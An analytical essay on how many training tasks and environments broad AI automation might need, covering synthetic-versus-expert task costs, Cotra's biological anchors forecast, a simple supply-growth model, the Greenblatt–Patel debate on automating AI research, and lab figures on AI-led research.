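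These numbers may be unreliable. The "real" data in the comparison seems to have been partly synthetic, since the paper describes its math problems as synthetic and says a generator produced its 256 math environments. The paper also reports that, for tasks, success falls to the real-only level at a ratio of 4.0 but is already 5% below that level at 3.4, which is impossible as stated. All the tests of synthetic data used one 8-billion-parameter model on math.

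The study of synthetic programming problems described earlier suggests the opposite, because adding 20,000 synthetic problems helped more on most measures than adding 56,000 real ones. By the formula above, κ would have to be at least 2.8, so each synthetic problem was worth more than a real one. The exact value means little because adding real problems barely helped in that study. Still, synthetic tasks can clearly be better than real ones when a developer chooses them well.

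### How a mix changes the totals

Suppose a developer wants the equivalent of 1.06 million expert-made tasks and pairs each expert-made task with a synthetic one. With a κ of 0.54, each pair is worth 1.54 expert-made tasks, so the developer needs about 690,000 pairs.

| Target and method | Expert-made tasks | Cost at $200 to $2,000 each | Building labor at 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 million, experts only | 1.06 million | $0.2 to $2.1 billion | 5,300 work-years |
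| 1.06 million, equal mix | 690,000 | $0.14 to $1.4 billion | 3,400 work-years |
| 10.6 million, experts only | 10.6 million | $2.1 to $21 billion | 53,000 work-years |
| 10.6 million, equal mix | 6.9 million | $1.4 to $14 billion | 34,000 work-years |

Mixing synthetic tasks with expert-written ones cuts the total cost by about a third. The synthetic tasks are a small part of that total, at $124,000 for the lower target and $1.2 million for the higher one, so making them cheaper would hardly change it. The saving is limited by how many synthetic tasks a developer can add before they stop helping.

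If better generators removed that limit and no expert-made tasks were needed, the equivalent of 10.6 million tasks would cost about $3.5 million at a κ of 0.54. Realistic office tasks would cost far more than 18 cents to generate, but even at $10 each the total would be under $200 million. DeepSeek and Agent-World have already trained models in environments made entirely by AI agents, so the limit found in one small math experiment may not apply to such environments.

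Experts and AI could also share the work on each task. If AI did most of the construction and reduced the expert's part from 10 hours to two, 10.6 million tasks would take 10,600 expert work-years instead of 53,000. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI was about three years away from building high-quality environments on its own, and he expected it to give people substantial help in building them well before then.

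Whether to buy environments or tasks depends partly on their relative price. According to He and colleagues, new environments give the most improvement per dollar until one costs roughly $40, about as much as 220 of their synthetic tasks. If the same ratio held at market prices, a $20,000 website replica would be a good purchase, since it costs as much as 10 to 100 expert-made tasks, but a $300,000 replica would often be too expensive, since it costs as much as 150 to 1,500.

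### What is hard to generate cheaply

A model can invent a company with customers, invoices and an expense policy, and practice there may teach another model to look up and follow rules. But the invented company won't have a real insurer's unwritten exceptions unless someone who knows them describes them. Foody argues that professional work depends on knowing both how people do a task in general and how a specific company does it, and that no model starts with this knowledge. His company, Mercor, sells that knowledge, so he has an interest in the claim, but the Chinese prices support it to some extent, since a full record of real work costs 3 to 10 times as much as a simpler trace of user behavior.

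Some of this knowledge may not be for sale. A company that records its employees' work has to trust the vendor to protect customer data and trade secrets. 虎嗅网 reports that a leak of four terabytes of data from Mercor led to a class action, and that Meta suspended its work with the company. Firms that own widely used software have an advantage. SemiAnalysis points out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, though company politics may slow its use of that information for training.

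Grading work that requires judgment would also be expensive if experts had to assess every attempt. If an expert earning $100 an hour spent an hour on each of 320 attempts, grading one task would cost $32,000, more than the most expensive tasks cost. Developers instead use model judges with scoring guides, which experts write only once. According to SemiAnalysis, people still wrote most of these guides in early 2026, although some companies were trying to have models write them. A guide written by a model may miss the same things that the model in training misses, and no interpreter or test suite will reveal the omission.

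For some of this work, developers can train the model to imitate good examples instead of building a grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this is more practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't. Imitation requires only one good attempt per task, instead of hundreds of scored ones. Developers would need fewer reinforcement learning tasks for judgment-heavy jobs, but they would still have to pay experts to produce or check the examples.

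## How far forecasts move when the numbers change

Broad automation might take one million training tasks or a hundred million, and the difference changes a forecast by changing how long the tasks take to make. If production grows quickly, a large error in the total can become a small error in the date. A forecast from 2020 is a useful precedent because it also turned an uncertain amount of training experience into a date, and we can now compare its assumptions with six years of data.

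### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, who wrote it at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the computing required. Her main estimates start from the speed of the human brain and use this formula:

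compute = operations per second × effective horizon length × number of data points

The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In Epoch AI's example, the horizon for a true-or-false question about a sentence might be the length of the sentence. A seven-hour office assignment scored once at the end could have a horizon of seven hours. The horizon for running a company could be years.

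The estimate is proportional to the horizon. For a small model that learns to pick up new video games as fast as a person does, Cotra assumed 10¹¹ operations per second, a horizon of one hour and about 3 billion parameters, which by her scaling rule require about 65 billion data points. Multiplying the operations per second by the horizon in seconds and the number of data points gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at her prices. A horizon of one minute would have reduced the cost to about $3 million.

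Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided that range into three parts.

| Horizon | Median length | Median compute (operations) | Practice implied (continuous years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 32 million |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 95 billion |
| Long | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 320 trillion |

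The last column divides the compute by 10¹⁶ operations per second, her central estimate for a transformative model. The result includes repeated practice, so it isn't the same as task-time.

Each step makes the horizon about a thousand times longer, so we expect compute to rise about a thousandfold too. Cotra's medians rise about 3,000-fold per step, while the medians in Epoch AI's summary (10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷) rise about 300-fold. These medians come from very wide probability distributions, so the discrepancy isn't important.

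Cotra thought short horizons could be enough to automate work made up of brief, repetitive tasks, such as customer service. But she suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might require equally slow feedback.

She also listed ways to avoid slow feedback. For example, people can reward early steps that they expect to help later, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although by her figures a game lasts about 20 minutes.

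The result is extremely sensitive to how much training has to happen at long horizons. In one of Cotra's models, a share q of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to a timescale ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of 150,000. How much long-horizon training is needed is another form of the transfer problem, with transfer from short tasks to long ones instead of from one job to another.

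### What has happened since 2020

Cotra's best guess for the median date was 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her alternatives as 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones. All three dates now look too late to many forecasters.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She was fairly accurate about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a median of 2043. When John Crox reran it with measured growth rates, the median was 2030.

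A rough calculation shows how growth and horizon length interact. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. If effective compute had grown at a constant rate from there, it would reach Cotra's three medians in these years:

| Horizon | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long | 2046 | 2034 |

(Cotra's own median was later partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.)

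Moving from the short horizon to the long one changes the forecast date by 7 years at the faster growth rate and by 13 at the slower one, so choosing the wrong horizon could have caused as large an error as choosing the wrong growth rate. Alexander argues that the horizon mattered little, since the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out and the middle one gives almost the same date as the average. That argument is reasonable for an average.

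Alexander also compares Cotra's horizons with measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon for software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

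METR's measure differs from the effective horizon length, despite the similar name. A model might learn to do day-long tasks mainly from shorter practice, so its success at them doesn't prove that it needed feedback on day-long tasks in training. Cotra also suggests that very long tasks may not need separate training, because most large software projects can be divided into pieces that take a few weeks. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might be a two-month task.

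Cotra's forecast was probably further off on the amount of practice than on the horizon. In the earlier worked example, a run with 6 × 10²⁶ operations gives the model about 685,000 continuous years of practice, counting all 320 attempts at each task. Cotra's medium horizon implies about 140,000 times as much. Current models can still do tasks that take hours, probably because they learned most of the necessary skills in pretraining, where every token provides feedback. Cotra had listed this as one of three possibilities.

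Her forecast also doesn't model how difficult it would be to get suitable training data and environments, as Holden Karnofsky (2021) points out in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A developer with enough chips might still have to wait for the data and environments.

### A simple model of growing supply

Suppose developers currently make tasks at a rate of r per year, and this rate grows continuously at a rate g. The total after t years is:

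total = (r ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Solving for the time needed to reach a total of N gives:

years = ln(1 + gN ÷ r) ÷ g

If output triples every year, g is 1.10. If it grows by 50% a year, g is 0.41. The next table shows how long it takes to accumulate different multiples of current yearly output.

| N ÷ r | Output triples yearly | Output grows 50% yearly | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 1 year |
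| 10 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 1,000 |

For large totals, if N is ten times the estimate, the date comes about two years later when output triples yearly and nearly six years later when it grows 50% yearly. If output stays constant, ten times as many tasks take ten times as long.

Growth could stop partway, which would make some forecasts far too early. If output triples each year for three years and then stays level, producing a total of 100 times the original yearly output takes 5.8 years instead of 4.3, a modest delay. But producing 1,000 times that output takes 39 years instead of 6.4.

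We need a value for r to apply the model to the earlier totals. If each task takes 10 hours, the previous section's figures for Mercor's contractors imply at most about 1.46 million tasks a year. That overstates how many tasks Mercor makes now, but it leaves out every other company.

| Tasks needed | Where the total comes from | Output triples yearly | Output grows 50% yearly | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
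| 1.06 million | 100 per listed task | 0.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 10.6 million | 1,000 per listed task | 2.0 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 22 million | 10,000 continuous years of four-hour tasks | 2.6 | 4.8 | 15 |
| 106 million | 10,000 per listed task | 4.0 | 8.4 | 73 |

The largest total is 100 times the smallest, but if output triples every year, reaching the largest takes only three and a half years longer. It would therefore be more useful for a forecaster to know how long the supply of tasks can keep growing than whether payroll needs 100 training tasks or 1,000. The limits on quality control described in the previous section could end that growth well before money runs out.

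### What the model leaves out

Transfer would reduce N, and poor quality would reduce the useful part of r. If output grows steadily, neither changes the date much unless the effect is large. Halving N brings the date forward by about 0.6 years if output triples each year, or 1.7 years if it grows 50% a year. If half the tasks turn out to be useless, the date is delayed by about the same amount.

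Obsolete tasks are a more serious problem when output grows slowly. Suppose half of the existing tasks become useless each year, because models have mastered them or the software has changed. Collecting 100 times the current yearly output in usable tasks then takes 4.7 years instead of 4.3 if output triples each year, and 11.6 instead of 9.2 if it grows by 50% a year. With no growth, the collection never exceeds about 1.4 times the yearly output, because old tasks eventually expire as fast as new ones arrive.

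The model also treats N as a single threshold, although a developer could automate some jobs long before covering the rest. And after an AI becomes competent, companies still have to adopt it. Patel doubts that this would take long. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI worker would be easier to bring in because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. He thinks adoption is slow today mostly because models can't yet do the work. But hospitals and banks would probably need time to change their rules and procedures, however capable the AI was.

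### Dates and the inputs they depend on

Forecasters often give dates for different events. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave his forecast in an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published as *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel's forecasts come from his December 2025 essay and an interview with the Limitless Podcast. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

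| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Greenblatt | AI research and development is fully automated | 2030 or 2031 (median) |
| Greenblatt | AI is better than people at any job | About 2033 (median) |
| Patel | AI can do 95% of knowledge-work jobs | 2035 to 2045 |
| Patel | General AI | 60% chance by 2040 |

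Kokotajlo's date had been late 2029 a few months earlier. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. The group's original model relies on METR's time horizons and effective compute, so the supply of tasks affects the model's forecasts only if it changes those trends.

Writing for Redwood Research in 2025, Greenblatt argued that better environments usually won't make AI capabilities jump, as some people expected they would once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had probably driven much of the recent progress already, so further improvements are part of the existing trend. A trend in AI progress is the sum of many advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it.

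He considered several ways he could be wrong. Companies might have only just started to take environments seriously, but they would be diverting effort from other work that was nearly as useful. AI might learn to build its own environments, but he expected this to happen gradually. Companies might have been wasting computing power by running training badly, but even a fourfold gain in efficiency would equal only about half a year of normal progress.

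In terms of the supply model, Greenblatt assumes that g stays near its recent value. Buying many more environments next year would therefore only keep a lab on the trend. His argument also implies that if the supply of good environments stopped growing, progress would fall below the trend unless something else made up for it. However, he estimates that a breakthrough large enough to break the trend happens in AI about once every ten years.

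By extrapolating the trend in 2025, he projected that AI would be able to complete half of all month-long software tasks within three years, provided the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. He thought full automation of AI research within three years was unlikely without a breakthrough. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%.

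Patel's dates depend mainly on when models can learn on the job. He expects companies to make significant progress on this by 2030 and to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he thinks human-level learning on the job could take 5 to 10 years from late 2025.

Without such learning, developers would need separate tasks for each employer, or 100 million by an earlier rough calculation. But a large N alone doesn't justify Patel's dates, because at the value of r used above, developers would have 100 million tasks in about four years if output tripled yearly and about eight if it grew by 50% a year. His dates also depend on tasks becoming obsolete quickly. He does argue this, saying that work requiring judgment and context changes from day to day, even for the same person.

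The founders of Mechanize expected automation to require data covering a much wider range of work. In the statement that launched the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) bet that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary labor, not from "geniuses in a data center". They said environments would have to cover long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with other people, and changes of plan after an interruption. They gave no date, but described the potential market as the $60 trillion a year paid in wages worldwide.

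Their position depends on N being large and transfer being weak until training becomes very broad. The 22 million tasks in the table above correspond to their estimate of 10,000 years. At 40 hours per task, close to Mechanize's own figure, the same contractors would need about four years if output tripled each year, eight if it grew by 50% a year, and 60 if it didn't grow. Automation could therefore come early or late even if the total is large.

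At least one large developer, Google, thinks Mechanize's work is valuable. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported Google's offer in August. By September, Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

### If AI research is automated first

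The total amount of task data and number of environments needed for the whole economy might not determine when AI becomes competent across most jobs. A company could train a model only for AI research, use it to develop better systems, and let those systems learn the other jobs with less data and fewer environments.

The number of tasks would not be much of an obstacle to the first step. Ho's list of AI research work has just over 60 tasks. Building 1,000 training tasks for each would mean about 60,000 in total, which Mercor's contractors could finish in 15 days at 10 hours per task. Even 10,000 for each would take five months. Few of those contractors could write good research tasks, but AI companies employ many people who could.

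In the debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt explains how such training might work. A developer could have a model train small language models as efficiently as possible on eight chips, or have it find a bug that someone has hidden in a training program. These tasks are easy to score, and a model can often see partial progress on them, unlike in much of mathematics. The developer could also turn the model's successful experiments into new environments.

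Greenblatt's median forecast is that once AI matches the best human researchers, it will make four or five years of progress in a single year. The number of chips wouldn't grow much in that year, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from better algorithms. He thinks five years of normal progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvement. The growth rates in Alexander's review (10.7-fold for effective compute and threefold for algorithms) imply nearly 11 years' worth, so the required acceleration may be larger than Greenblatt suggests.

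He expects the resulting systems to learn jobs quickly as they work, rather than know every job in advance, because they would have trained in a huge variety of environments where they had to adapt. As an early sign, he says current models can learn as much about a large code base in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, but not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. He adds that AI that excelled at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world even if it never became good at politics or management.

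The supply model shows why the objection is strong. Suppose broad automation requires 1,000 times as many tasks as people now make in a year, and yearly output grows 50% a year. People would need 14.8 years to make them. If automated research raised output a hundredfold after four years, the tasks would be ready after 5.4 years. With the same increase in output, 100 times the current yearly output would be ready after 4.2 years. In both cases, the first four years are spent waiting for research to be automated, so a tenfold difference in N, the number of tasks required, changes the date by little more than a year.

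### Patel's answer

Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build one that has it, a problem people have struggled with for most of a century.

In the August debate, he argued that progress since GPT-3 has depended heavily on data from human experts, and that an automated researcher would have no substitute for it. He doubts that developers could have made GPT-3.5 much better at programming without experts. He also thinks it would be hard to know whether a new system had learned skills that can't be tested in a simulation, such as negotiating a trade deal. For example, people learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing only by evaluating it after OpenAI had trained it.

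Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference to AI research. He gives more credit to a better understanding of which environments to build and to AI's help in building them. He said the training tasks for Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, are probably quite unlike its real uses, with transfer and a small amount of realistic data making up the difference. Under the supply model, losing two doublings would set developers back about 1.3 years if output triples yearly, or 3.4 years if it grows 50% a year.

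They also disagreed about what spending shows. Patel pointed to the price Google was paying for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that labs spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up a small percentage of the economy, though the economy would halt without it.

Both can be right. Under the earlier formula for dividing a budget between tasks and computing, if a lab spends a twentieth as much on tasks as on computing, raising task spending by 10% helps a twentieth as much as raising computing by 10%. But if the lab spent nothing on tasks, training would have no benefit. Forecasters need to know what happens between these extremes, when the supply of expert data grows more slowly than everything else.

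Patel's argument is strongest if some tasks can come only from people or from real workplaces. In the example where N is 1,000 times yearly output, suppose automated research can't help with a tenth of the tasks. If people work only on those from the start, the work takes 9.2 years instead of 5.4. The number of tasks that automated research can't help with matters more than the total, and nobody has measured it.

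Patel has become less skeptical. He wrote in his introduction to the debate that Greenblatt had made a good case that such an acceleration is plausible. Greenblatt conceded that AI might struggle most with decisions about very large experiments, because developers get only a few attempts at them and little feedback to train on.

### How much AI speeds up research so far

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures on AI's role in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

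AI led 26% of the research work, but the speedup depends on how much time that saved. If that work had taken no time and the other 74% had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because supervising AI takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no time and all changes were the same size, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

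Individual staff may gain more than these calculations suggest. In a post on the reading list from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt doubted that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it had. In Patel's September panel, Schulman explained that large gains in programming have had a limited effect because the model's weak judgment in other parts of the job still holds researchers back, even though it may write far more code than a person.

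In March, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, there is no sign in either company's figures that this is about to happen. But the rise in the share of work that AI leads, from under 1% to 26%, took only six months, and under the same simple assumptions, research speed grows faster than that share. Research would go twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.
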